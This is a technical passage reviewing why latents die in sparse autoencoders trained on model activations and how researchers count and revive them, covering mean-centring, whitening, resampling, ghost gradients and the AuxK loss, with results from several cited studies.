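The encoder weights can adapt to a large mean much faster than the bias can. Weights are multiplied by the input, so a small change in a weight has a large effect when the input is large, whereas a change in the bias is only added. Simon and colleagues found that the ratio of the weight gradient to the bias gradient grew in proportion to ‖μ‖. Even when they forced every parameter to move by the same amount at each step, the latents learned the mean within a few thousand steps, while the bias hardly moved if the mean was large.

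The latents also remove the error that would train the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. When the weights were trained too, the bias reached only 87% after a million steps.

The recovery of dead latents depends on the absolute size of the activation mean as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and the autoencoders for both started with about 98% of latents dead. The mean has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3 and 83% for ESM3.

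As Norton notes, Adam moves each parameter by at most about the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.001, each entry of the bias can therefore move by about 100 in 100,000 steps, which is too little to reach AlphaFold3's activation mean. The activations have 384 dimensions, so even if the mean were spread evenly over them, each entry would have to move by about 4,000.

The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual, but its reconstruction passes through a ReLU. It therefore gives no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations, and it did not make the bias learn faster. It helped by training dead-by-TopK latents to stay above zero while the activations around them were falling. It prevented nearly all collateral deaths up to γ = 20, but almost none at γ = 30. Latents that start below zero, which the auxiliary loss cannot train directly,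 also make up more of the remaining deaths at high γ.

One result does not fit this account well. In a separate experiment with artificial data at γ = 40, the auxiliary loss eliminated almost all dead latents after about 800,000 steps. According to the formula, 46% of latents should have started below zero, where the auxiliary loss gives no gradient.

### Subtracting the mean

If the mean causes these deaths, subtracting it before training should prevent them. Simon and colleagues did this by setting the initial pre-encoder bias to the centre of the activations. At the start of training, each latent's pre-activation is then w·(x − μ), with no constant shift.

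Centring reduced the share of latents that started dead from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, and from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3. The share changed little on models with a low γ, such as GPT-2. On artificial data with γ = 40, centring also cut the reconstruction error by a factor of about ten and raised the average best cosine similarity between the latents and the true directions from 0.38 to 0.97.

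Simon and colleagues tested whether the latents for layer 24 of ESM3 corresponded to known biology. They took 187 concepts from a protein database and counted how many were detected by at least one latent with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 measures accuracy and is lowered by both false alarms and misses.

| Latents in the dictionary | Concepts found without centring | Concepts found with centring |
|---|---|---|
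| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

So a centred SAE with 2,048 latents found more concepts than an uncentred one with 8,192. The number of live latents may not explain the whole difference. In the main training runs on this layer, about 75% of the uncentred latents were dead at the end. If that also held for the uncentred SAE with 8,192 latents, it had about 2,000 live ones, roughly the total number in the centred SAE. Some of those live latents probably reconstructed the mean instead of representing concepts.

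A lower death rate does not always mean that an SAE finds more concepts. In another comparison on ESM3, normalising and rescaling each activation vector reduced the share of dead latents to about 20%, but the resulting SAE found fewer concepts than the uncentred one.

The choice of centre matters in some models. A few inputs with extremely long activation vectors can pull the arithmetic mean away from where most activations lie. Simon and colleagues therefore used the geometric median by default, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all activations. For 15 of the 19 models the two centres were nearly the same. In the other four, the arithmetic mean was much worse:

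| Model and layer | Dead without centring | Dead with arithmetic mean | Dead with geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

The two centres differed most in these layers. Using the arithmetic mean there introduces a new offset, which can be worse than the original.

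Centring also reduced the share of dead latents in JumpReLU SAEs, which do not use TopK but set a latent to zero unless its pre-activation exceeds a learned threshold. On the image model DINOv2-L, the share fell from 62.8% to zero. It also fell to zero on AlphaFold3, but more than 640 latents then fired on each input, over ten times the intended 64. Centring does not prevent latents from dying during training because of the strong penalties or high learning rates described earlier.

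The technique is older than this explanation of it. Simon and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic initialised the bias to the mean in 2023 but dropped this step in later work, and that Gao and colleagues used centring without testing its effect separately.

### The same ratio in other networks

Norton tested the ratio outside SAEs, under the name "offset". In the game-playing agents described earlier, a fixed random encoder turns each screen into 3,136 numbers, which are the input to a trained layer of 64 ReLU units. A Pong screen is mostly a bright, unchanging background, and the encoder outputs had a median offset of 27.54, compared with an offset of 0.904 for the GPT-2 activations in the same study.

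Centring the screens by subtracting their average raised the number of live units in Pong from 3–6 to 59–63. All the agents then reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, whereas none did within 50 million steps on the original screens. In Breakout, centring kept more units alive but did not clearly raise the average score.

These results support the idea that a large mean leads to dead units, but initialisation alone probably doesn't explain all of them. With symmetric random weights, a mean offset should put at most about half the units below zero at the start. More than 90% of the units in Pong were dead at the end, so many probably died during training, although Norton could not measure how many.

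SAEs on GPT-2 gave more direct evidence. When Norton raised the offset to four or eight times its normal value and used a learning rate of 0.001, most of the latents that ended up dead had started alive. Most of these died within the first 50 steps, far earlier than the collateral deaths in Simon and colleagues' experiments. Norton suggests that large steps are a second cause of death. One Adam step can move a unit's pre-activation by roughly the learning rate times the number of inputs if the changes to all its weights push in the same direction. The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the offset. In the agents and image classifiers, changing the offset also changed the overall size of the inputs, which could have affected the steps too.

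### When the variance lies in a few directions

In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, subtracting the average activation reduced the share of latents dead at initialisation from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Evo1 is therefore an exception to the claim Simon and colleagues make in a summary for the ICML conference, that this subtraction eliminates dead latents in every model they tested.

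Four of the 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance in Evo1's activations. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data varies along them. The derivation of the death formulas assumes that the signal has about the same standard deviation for every latent, which fails when the variance is concentrated in so few directions. A latent whose weights align with the main components has a strong signal and is often in the top k, but other latents have weak signals and may never be selected. All the latents that were dead after centring were dead-by-TopK, and the median signal variance of the live latents was 2.9 times that of the dead ones.

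Signal strength does not fully separate the two groups. If two latents respond to the same component but one responds less strongly, both reach their highest values on the same inputs, so the weaker one can rank below the stronger one every time.

PCA whitening removes the imbalance by rotating the activations onto their principal components and scaling each to the same variance. It reduced the initial death rate to zero in every model that Simon and colleagues tested. On Evo1, partial whitening was enough. Scaling the original dimensions separately only lowered the rate from 73% to 49%, because the dimensions were still correlated.

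Whitening makes an error along a component that had very little variance count as much as an error along the largest one. This may be undesirable if the largest components contain most of the structure one wants to interpret.

A less drastic change is to remove only the largest component, as Delisle and Tan (2026) did in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers of ten language models, this component contained 70–99.9% of the variance. They trained SAEs on the rest of the activation, then added the component back. This reduced the error outside the component by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Their main concern was that SAEs trained from different random starts reconstructed the large component with different latents.

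A dominant component in the raw activations does not always leave many latents dead. In GPT-2, it contained 97% of the variance, yet Simon and colleagues found that centring was enough to avoid this. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dominant component's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% when Delisle and Tan left out the first position of each text. So a few very long activation vectors can produce most of the variance without affecting how latents rank on the other inputs. Simon and colleagues avoid this problem by normalising the vectors before they measure how widely the variance is spread.

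In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) change the SAE's starting weights rather than the activations. Their Active Subspace Initialization finds the principal components of the centred activations and keeps the first 768 by default. It then projects each latent's random decoder direction onto the space these components span and copies the result to the encoder. All latents therefore start in directions where the data varies substantially.

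The method worked well on the outputs of attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. For an SAE with 32,768 latents on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the average number of dead latents from 16,144 to 4. With about a million latents, it reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%, but only when used with SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates a parameter and its running averages only when its gradient is nonzero. Starting in the high-variance directions matters, because projecting the weights onto a random subspace made the results worse.

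Fewer dead latents did not always mean better reconstruction. In layer 7, the new method left 5,308 latents dead and the auxiliary loss left only 98, yet the new method had the lower reconstruction error.

On Evo1, Simon and colleagues found that the method helped only when they kept one or two components, which forces the whole dictionary to start on a line or a plane. With more components, the largest one still dominated. Wang and colleagues report that if many latents can fire early in training but fewer can later, the latents drift away from the chosen subspace and the benefit largely disappears.

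Both groups use an "effective rank" to measure how widely the variance is spread, but they define it differently. Wang and colleagues calculate it from the standard deviation along each component, whereas Simon and colleagues use the variance, which gives large components more weight. If one component has a standard deviation of 100 and 99 others have a standard deviation of 1, the effective rank is about 20 by the first definition and 1.1 by the second. The attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension by the first definition. Simon and colleagues' guideline of using whitening when the rank is below about 2% uses the second definition, so the two percentages are not comparable.

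Wang and colleagues show a strong correlation between low effective rank and dead latents but do not establish the cause. The activation mean may be part of it. They compute the rank after centring, but their SAEs receive uncentred activations, start with zero biases and have no pre-encoder bias. A latent that starts below zero on every input therefore has no shared bias to revive it. If the mean lies mostly outside the chosen subspace, projecting the encoder weights onto that subspace also removes most of the shift w·μ, so the method could reduce dead latents whether they come from low rank or from the mean.

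Effective rank also doesn't explain some of their own results. In SAEs trained on the residual stream (the running sum of layer outputs) of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents and 32 active per input, 46% of latents were dead at layer 15 but only 0.26% at layer 23. The effective ranks at the two layers were almost equal, at 3,611 and 3,634 out of 4,096.

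## How many latents are dead in trained sparse autoencoders

The measured share of dead latents in a trained SAE depends partly on how researchers count them. They can't run an SAE on every possible input, so they count the latents that never activate on a sample of inputs or during a window of training. The size of the sample or window differs a hundredfold between teams.

### How long a latent must stay silent

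*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and called a latent dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Gao and colleagues adopted the same number. Simon and colleagues used 256,000 examples during training and 100,000 held-out examples afterwards. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used 5 million activation vectors from a forecasting network.

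Suppose a latent fires on each input independently with probability p. The probability that it never fires on N inputs is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN) when p is small. A sample of 100,000 tokens therefore misses a latent that fires on average once in a million tokens with probability e^(−0.1), or about 90%. If a latent doesn't fire on any of N inputs, we can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N.

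| Window | Misses a latent that fires once in 100,000 inputs | Misses a latent that fires once in a million inputs | Densities ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 37% | 90% | above 1 in 33,000 |
| 256,000 | 8% | 77% | above 1 in 85,000 |
| 1 million | 0.005% | 37% | above 1 in 333,000 |
| 5 million | almost never | 0.7% | above 1 in 1.7 million |
| 10 million | almost never | 0.005% | above 1 in 3.3 million |

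The errors are larger because neighbouring tokens are not independent. A latent that always fires on ten tokens in a row has a tenth as many separate chances to appear. If it fires on one token in a million on average, a 10-million-token window misses it 37% of the time.

Larger dictionaries need longer windows. In the SAEs of Simon and colleagues, death rates levelled off once the window reached about 100,000 inputs, but most of those SAEs had 8,192 latents, and 64 fired on each input, for an average density of 0.8%. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues had 33.6 million latents, and fewer than 300 fired on an average token, so 100,000 tokens would produce fewer than 30 million firings. Even if no latent fired twice, at least 3.5 million would look dead.

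*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) counts dead latents in the same SAEs over two windows, 100 and 1,000 training steps. The SAEs are ReLU models with an L1 penalty and 10,240 latents, trained on three layers of a protein model. Because the batch sizes differed, the windows correspond to different numbers of tokens.

| Layer | Tokens in the short window | Dead | Tokens in the long window | Dead |
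|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 410,000 | 580 | 4.1 million | 533 |
| 4 | 205,000 | 51 | 2.0 million | 9 |
| 6 | 102,000 | 160 | 1.0 million | 155 |

The longer window lowered the count by 8% in layer 2 and 3% in layer 6, but by 82% in layer 4, so no fixed factor converts a count from one window to another. The training data for these SAEs contained only about 12 million tokens, repeated many times, so one full pass would show exactly which latents never fire on that data.

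A count of dead latents over a running window during training also lags, because a latent that stops activating is not counted as dead until a full window has passed.

### Densities and greatest pre-activations

A histogram of activation densities is more informative than a count of dead latents because it separates latents that fire once in a thousand inputs from those that fire once in a million. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) plots such histograms for a large open collection of SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models, using 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens. In a sample that size, a latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has less than a 1% chance of never firing. The histograms show mostly low densities with long tails, but the paper doesn't convert them into a percentage of dead latents.

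Another useful measurement is each latent's greatest pre-activation on a sample. In a TopK SAE, it distinguishes latents that are dead-by-ReLU on that sample from those that are dead-by-TopK. It also distinguishes latents that nearly fire from those that stay far below zero. Suppose a latent's pre-activations are normally distributed with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2. It fires only when its pre-activation is more than five standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in 3.5 million inputs. On 100,000 inputs it will probably stay silent, with a greatest pre-activation of around −1.5. If the mean were −20, the greatest pre-activation would be around −11.5 and the latent would in practice never fire. Such extrapolations are unreliable when the pre-activations are heavy-tailed.

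To be certain that a latent is dead, we need a limit on the size of the inputs. If the vector x − b_pre is never longer than R, a latent cannot fire on any input when its encoder bias is at or below −R times the length of its encoder weights.

### Counts from 2024

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, all with a ReLU and an L1 penalty.

| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
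|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | about 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4.19 million | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | about 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. The encoder in these SAEs does not subtract a pre-encoder bias, so no shared bias could revive latents whose pre-activations were below zero on every input. The totals do not show how many latents died this way.

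Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents when they took no countermeasures. With a different initialisation and the auxiliary loss, only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. Comparing these two figures is a better way to judge the countermeasures than comparing the 7% with the 65% from Templeton and colleagues, whose SAEs also differed in activation function, size and language model.

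### Counts from 2025 and 2026

In recent tests by Simon and colleagues, the share of dead latents ranged from below 5% to above 95% across models. For every language model, at least one setting left no latents dead, but for many protein and image models, most latents were dead even at the best setting. These dictionaries were thousands of times smaller than the largest ones from 2024, so the language model result may not hold for larger dictionaries.

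*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) used TopK SAEs for medical search. Each input was a vector embedding of a whole text, and the loss covered both reconstruction and matching questions to relevant documents. With 9,216 latents, the share that were dead fell steeply as k increased.

| Latents active per input (k) | Auxiliary loss | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | No | 29.4% | 6,500 |
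| 128 | No | 14.1% | 7,900 |
| 256 | No | 4.1% | 8,800 |
| 64 | Yes | 0.4% | 9,200 |

Bouchacourt and Brison centred the data by initialising the pre-encoder bias to the data's geometric median, so a large activation mean is unlikely to explain the 29.4%. Competition among latents for the k places fits the pattern better.

Other studies also found more dead latents in sparser SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test on artificial data with known features, reports that dead latents increased in two variants of TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, when only 15 latents fired per input, even with an auxiliary loss. BatchTopK picks the largest activations across a whole batch, and Matryoshka SAEs contain nested smaller dictionaries that must each reconstruct the input. In the weather model, SAEs with a low k needed much more data to clear their dead latents, and some still had dead latents when training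 ended, so the share of dead latents depends partly on when training stops.

The protein SAEs with two windows had low death rates, at most 5.7%, but they were not very sparse. In two of the three layers, the average number of latents firing per token exceeded the number of dimensions in the activations.

### The ultralow-density cluster

Many latents fire rarely, but often enough that they aren't counted as dead. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic plotted the densities of latents in SAEs for a one-layer language model and found two separate peaks. They named the lower-density peak the ultralow-density cluster. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the latents in this cluster fired very rarely, had no obvious meaning, and made up most of the dictionary in very wide SAEs.

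*Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, an earlier forum post, found a hint of two kinds of latent by comparing each latent with the most similar one in a larger dictionary. Some latents had a near-perfect match, while for others the closest match had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The post tentatively explained the unmatched latents as dead or the product of noise.

Neel Nanda, in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), reproduced the cluster in an autoencoder with 16,384 latents, trained on another one-layer language model. None of the latents was completely dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. In the Anthropic dictionary he used for comparison, 4% of latents were dead and 7% were ultralow. Part of this gap comes from definitions, since the Anthropic team counted latents as ultralow only if they fired on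 fewer than one token in a million. The two projects also used different methods to reset latents that had stopped firing.

Nanda then found that the encoder vectors of his ultralow latents pointed in nearly the same direction. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with the group's average direction was above 0.95. Latents with the same encoder direction differ only in the scale of their response and the threshold at which they fire, so nearly 10,000 latents were acting almost as a single detector. On one input, 95% of them fired together. Their decoder directions had little in common, though.

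A second SAE trained from a different random start produced almost the same shared direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two averages. Nanda could not find a meaning for this direction. When he forced the weights to be at right angles to it, a new cluster formed around a different direction.

### Encoder weights that act as a negative bias

Anthropic proposed an explanation in February 2024. The shared direction puts nearly all its weight on language model neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Ordinary latents have similar weights on these neurons but also have large weights on others.

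After the SAE subtracts the pre-encoder bias, a weakly active neuron gives the encoder an almost constant input. If the neuron's activation is usually near 0 and its entry in b_pre is 0.1, the encoder receives about −0.1 on almost every token. If a latent has a weight of 0.4 on each of 50 such neurons, they contribute 50 × 0.4 × (−0.1) = −2 to its pre-activation, so a latent with an encoder bias of zero would behave as if its bias were −2.

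Gradient descent builds up these weights by itself. Let c be the vector of these neurons' constant values, and suppose the loss would fall if a latent fired less strongly. A plain gradient descent step that lowers the encoder bias by δ also changes the weights on these neurons by −δc, so their contribution to the pre-activation falls by δ‖c‖². A latent that never develops a useful decoder direction gets many such steps and few opposite ones. According to Anthropic, its weights on all other neurons shrink toward zero at the same time.

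The vector c is the same for every latent, so the latents' encoder weights converge on one direction. Because c depends mainly on the language model's activations, a different random initialization gives the same result. The gradient for the decoder does not contain c, so nothing makes the decoder directions converge.

This effective bias, b_j + w_j·c, is closely related to the constant shift that a large activation mean causes, but it arises during training rather than from the random initial weights. If b_pre exactly matched the usual activations of the weak neurons, c would be zero and these weights could not act as a bias.

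Anthropic hypothesized that the L1 penalty caused the cluster by killing latents before they found a useful direction, and asked readers to treat the whole update like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The alignment of the encoder vectors is good evidence that something repeatedly pushed these latents to fire less, but weaker evidence that the L1 penalty was responsible, because interference with other latents would push in the same direction.

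A reader of Nanda's post had similarly suggested that ultralow latents are slowly dying, and that they share a direction because they fire least often in that direction. Such latents change very slowly because they rarely get a gradient. With batches of 4,096 tokens, a latent that fires once in a million tokens gets one about every 244 steps. Consistent with the reader's suggestion, the Anthropic researchers had noticed that longer training killed more of the ultralow latents.

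In Nanda's training run, the densities of the ultralow latents began to rise after about 1.6 billion of the 2 billion tokens. Many went from below one in 100,000 to between one in 30,000 and one in 10,000. Until then he had regularly reset latents below one in 100,000, which makes the rise harder to interpret, but at least some of these latents were not steadily becoming inactive.

### What the learned biases look like

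If encoder weights can lower a latent's average pre-activation as a negative bias does, a histogram of encoder biases may not show which latents are close to dying. In the Anthropic run, large negative biases distinguished the ultralow latents from the rest. The reader who checked Nanda's SAE found that its ultralow latents did not have more negative biases than the others. Anthropic's account could explain this, since the negative contribution may come from the weights instead. The average pre-activation, b_j + w_j·(μ − b_pre), is a better quantity to plot because it includes the contributions of both the bias and the weights.

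There is little evidence on the overall distribution of biases. In a forum comment, the developer of the ProLU activation function estimated from memory that 80–99% of learned biases were negative, and expected the share to vary with the strength of the L1 penalty. ProLU uses the bias only as a firing threshold, and a positive bias has no effect, so this estimate may not carry over to ReLU SAEs.

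The L1 penalty and interference give useful latents negative biases too, so a histogram of mostly negative biases would not be a sign that many latents are dead.

### Silent, rare and useless latents

A latent that fires rarely may respond to something rare. McDougall and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict which texts would activate the latent. The predictions were somewhat better for latents with lower densities. When Nanda reset every latent with a density below one in 100,000, he accepted that his SAE could not learn features that rare.

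A latent can fire often without being useful, for example when a large activation mean keeps it on for every input. But *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds that many latents with densities above 10% are meaningful. McDougall and colleagues used a penalty that removed all latents above this density, so the low densities in their collection are partly a result of that choice.

Deleting latents and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes is a direct test of their usefulness. Nanda's full SAE preserved 92% of the benefit that the language model got from the layer. Without the ultralow latents it still preserved about 91%, so 60% of the dictionary contributed about one percentage point. Deleting latents that never activate on the test data changes nothing, but some of them may matter on other data, since a latent for computer code will look dead on a sample of novels.

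One also cannot tell from a count why latents died. The 65% of latents that were dead in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE could include some that started below zero, some that the L1 penalty later made inactive, and some that needed more training to learn a useful direction. To separate these causes, one would have to count dead latents at initialisation and follow individual latents through training, as Simon and colleagues did on artificial data.

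Comparisons that change only one setting are more informative. In the medical SAEs, adding the auxiliary loss at k = 64 cut the share of dead latents from 29.4% to 0.4%. The data therefore contained inputs that most of the dead latents could have fired on. The comparison does not show whether the revived latents represented anything new.

Zero gradients cannot explain every dead latent in these counts. In *SynthSAEBench*, the latents counted as dead over a million samples still fired occasionally, so they received some gradients. The proposed explanation is that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima, where these occasional updates do not move a latent toward a more useful direction.

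## Methods that reset dead latents or give them a gradient

A dead latent gets no gradient from the ordinary loss, so reviving it requires another change. Resampling overwrites the latent's weights, while ghost gradients and AuxK add a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual. Each method can lower the number of dead latents, but a lower count alone does not mean that the method worked, because a latent can fire regularly and still contribute almost nothing.

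### Resampling

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used resampling on ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, their procedure does the following:

1. Find every latent that has not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the loss on each of 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
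4. Scale the drawn input to length 1 and make it the latent's decoder direction.
5. Point the encoder weights in the same direction, with a fifth of the average length of the live latents' encoder weights, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Clear the running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for the changed parameters.

In a forum discussion of the 2022 toy-data experiments by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, one participant similarly suggested restarting dead latents from the inputs that the model reconstructs worst. But they worried that many latents would then learn the same feature.

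Drawing inputs at random reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The probability of drawing an input is proportional to the square of its loss, which is mostly squared error, so an input whose residual is twice as long is about 16 times as likely to be drawn. If inputs that share one missing feature make up 5% of the total probability, they are used to reset about 50 of every 1,000 dead latents. Very long activation vectors can also distort the draw, because a vector ten times as long as the others, with the same relative error, is 10,000 times as likely to be drawn. Scaling all inputs to the same length, as Gao and colleagues do, avoids this.

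The short encoder weights keep the reset latent from overshooting. Suppose the live latents have encoder weights of length 1, and the drawn input has length 10 after the SAE subtracts the pre-encoder bias. Suppose also that the reconstruction falls short by 3 along the input's direction. The reset latent fires at 2 on this input and reduces the shortfall to 1, so the squared error in this direction falls from 9 to 1. With full-length encoder weights, it would fire at 10 and raise the squared error to 49. Because its bias is zero, the latent also fires on every other input that has a positive dot product with its new direction. The average loss can therefore rise just after a reset, until training makes the latent more selective.

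A drawn input usually contains features that other latents already represent. If it consists of four perpendicular features of equal strength and only one is missing from the reconstruction, the input has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the missing feature, while the residual points exactly along that feature. Some later versions of resampling therefore use the residual for the new decoder direction.

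Clearing Adam's averages matters more when the window for counting a latent as dead is short. The documentation of AI Safety Foundation's *Adam Optimizer with a reset method* explains that these averages become incorrect when someone edits the parameters by hand. With Adam's usual settings, the average of squared gradients keeps 99.9% of its value at each step. After 12,500 steps without a gradient, about four millionths remains, so clearing it changes little. After 100 steps, about 90% remains, and unless it is cleared, Adam will use the old weights' gradients to scale updates to the new weights.

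Clearing the averages can also make the first steps too large. Adam corrects for averages that start at zero, but the correction shrinks as the step count grows. If the optimiser keeps its old count, a steady gradient produces steps of up to about six and a half times the learning rate.

In the Anthropic dictionary that Nanda used for comparison, 4% of latents were still dead after resampling. Gao and colleagues resampled four times in their GPT-2 comparison models, which did not use TopK. These models generally ended with few dead latents, about as many as, or fewer than, the TopK models trained with AuxK. The TopK models still reconstructed better than the ReLU models at the same sparsity, so dead latents do not explain that difference.

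In Nanda's replication, resets kept every latent firing but left most of them in the nearly useless ultralow cluster described earlier.

### Ghost gradients

Resampling changes a latent abruptly, and a dead latent does not learn between resets. In a short Anthropic note from January 2024, *Ghost grads*, Jermyn and Templeton proposed ghost gradients as an improvement. Some later papers, including one by Simon and colleagues, credit the method to Bricken and colleagues instead.

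At each training step, the method passes the input through the dead latents alone, with an exponential in place of the ReLU. A latent with pre-activation u gets the value exp(u), which is positive and has a nonzero slope even when u is negative. The extra loss, written out in *A note on ghost grads*, is

L_ghost = ‖s·W_dec f_ghost − r‖²

where f_ghost contains the exponential values of the dead latents and zeros for the live ones, r is the residual, and s is a scale factor. Jermyn and Templeton choose s so that the dead latents' combined output is half as long as the residual. They then scale the whole term to match the ordinary reconstruction loss. The gradient treats both scale factors as constants.

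If θ is the angle between this output and the residual, the loss before the second scaling is ‖r‖²(5/4 − cos θ). The loss is lowest when the output points in the same direction as the residual, but it never reaches zero because the output is always shorter than the residual.

If only one latent is dead, it has to supply the whole output. The gradient then raises its pre-activation on an input only if its decoder direction is within 60 degrees of the residual, and lowers it otherwise. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost never that close, so the decoder direction has to turn toward the residual before the pre-activation can rise.

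The exponential also gives larger gradients to latents that are closer to firing. Its slope at u = −2 is about 3,000 times its slope at u = −10. Adam partly compensates for this because it rescales each parameter's gradient separately.

*A note on ghost grads* warns against adding the decoder's bias to the dead latents' output, a mistake its author had found in a couple of independent implementations. The ordinary reconstruction already includes this bias, so adding it again changes the target from r to r minus the bias. The dead latents then learn to cancel a constant vector as well as reconstruct what the ordinary reconstruction misses.

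In February 2024, Anthropic reported a different bug in its own code, which had marked every latent as dead for the first steps of training, so all latents received ghost gradients. Removing the bug made the ordinary training loss worse. The benefit in these runs therefore came from giving every latent a gradient early on, before it could die, as well as from reviving dead ones.

The same update described ghost gradients as a big improvement on one-layer language models, but initial experiments on larger models showed little difference. In March 2024, Anthropic wrote that several earlier techniques no longer gave meaningful improvements after bug fixes and other changes to its training. It added a notice to the February update saying that its view of ghost gradients had changed.

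Google DeepMind replicated ghost grads in a 2024 progress update and found that the method did worse than resampling. In the original version, the extra loss is as large as the reconstruction loss even if only one latent in 10,000 is dead. Multiplying the extra loss by the proportion of dead latents makes it 10,000 times smaller in that case. This change made ghost grads competitive with resampling, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch.

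It is not obvious why this correction helps. A dead latent's own weights receive only ghost gradients, and Adam largely cancels a constant factor that scales all of a parameter's gradients. The correction may work through the pre-encoder bias, which dead and live latents share. It may also help latents that have just revived, because Adam sets the size of their next steps using an average of squared gradients that still includes the ghost gradients.

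These reports were short updates that both teams asked readers to treat as work in progress. Both teams reported that ghost gradients had no clear advantage over well-tuned alternatives.

### AuxK

AuxK, the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, also trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual, but uses only the most active ones. The algorithm marks a latent as dead if it has not fired for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million. For each input, it selects the k_aux dead latents with the largest pre-activations and decodes them into an estimate ê of the residual e. The full loss is

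L + α‖e − ê‖²

where L is the ordinary loss and α is usually 1/32. Gao and colleagues set k_aux to a power of two near half the number of input dimensions, for example 512 for GPT-2 small. They found that AuxK adds only about 10% to the computing cost, because it reuses the pre-activations that the SAE has already computed. At large scale the term very occasionally produced an invalid number, and they then set it to zero for that step.

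Training was not very sensitive to α or k_aux. Adam may partly explain this, since the auxiliary term supplies the whole gradient for a dead latent's weights and α only changes the gradient's scale, which Adam largely normalizes. Later users have chosen other values of α. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives 0.1 as an example, about three times the usual value.

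Gao and colleagues compared AuxK with tied initialisation, which starts each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. The latent then initially fires on inputs that contain some of the direction it adds to the reconstruction, so its output is more likely to be useful from the start. The comparison used a GPT-2 small SAE with 2 million latents, 32 of them active per input. Without either measure, up to 90% of latents were dead. With one or both, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell. They attribute most of the improvement to the combination. In a smaller SAE, tied initialisation also substantially improved reconstruction.

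The largest SAE, in which 7% of latents were dead, used both measures, but it was trained on GPT-4 activations and had 16 million latents. The 90% and 7% figures therefore come from different setups, and the drop between them is not due to AuxK alone. The largest SAE also had not converged when training stopped.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained standard SAEs without AuxK, using 16,384 latents and 50 million tokens of activations from Qwen3-8B. Between 61% and 83% of latents were dead, depending on the layer. For Gemma-2-2B, the range was 54–69%. In the paper's main runs, which used AuxK and wider dictionaries, at most 1% of latents were dead.

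### Latents that AuxK does not reach

Gao and colleagues apply a ReLU after the TopK selection to rule out negative values. This makes no visible difference to the ordinary reconstruction, since the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive. But even the largest pre-activations among dead latents may be negative, in which case a ReLU inside the auxiliary term blocks their gradients.

With this ReLU, a dead latent gets a gradient only from inputs where its pre-activation is positive and among the k_aux largest of the dead latents. Dead-by-TopK latents can meet both conditions, but dead-by-ReLU latents never have a positive pre-activation, which is why AuxK works poorly when a large activation mean puts many latents below zero. In an SAE that uses only a ReLU, every latent that never activates is dead-by-ReLU, so AuxK with this ReLU would give none of them a gradient.

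Such latents can still change through the shared pre-encoder bias. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the auxiliary term decodes only the positive parts of the 256 largest dead pre-activations, but its gradient also reaches this bias. This hardly mattered in the paper's SAEs, which had at most three dead latents out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint.

Replacing the ReLU inside the auxiliary term gives negative latents a gradient, but the choice of replacement matters. The table compares four functions for one dead latent. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small number, here 0.01.

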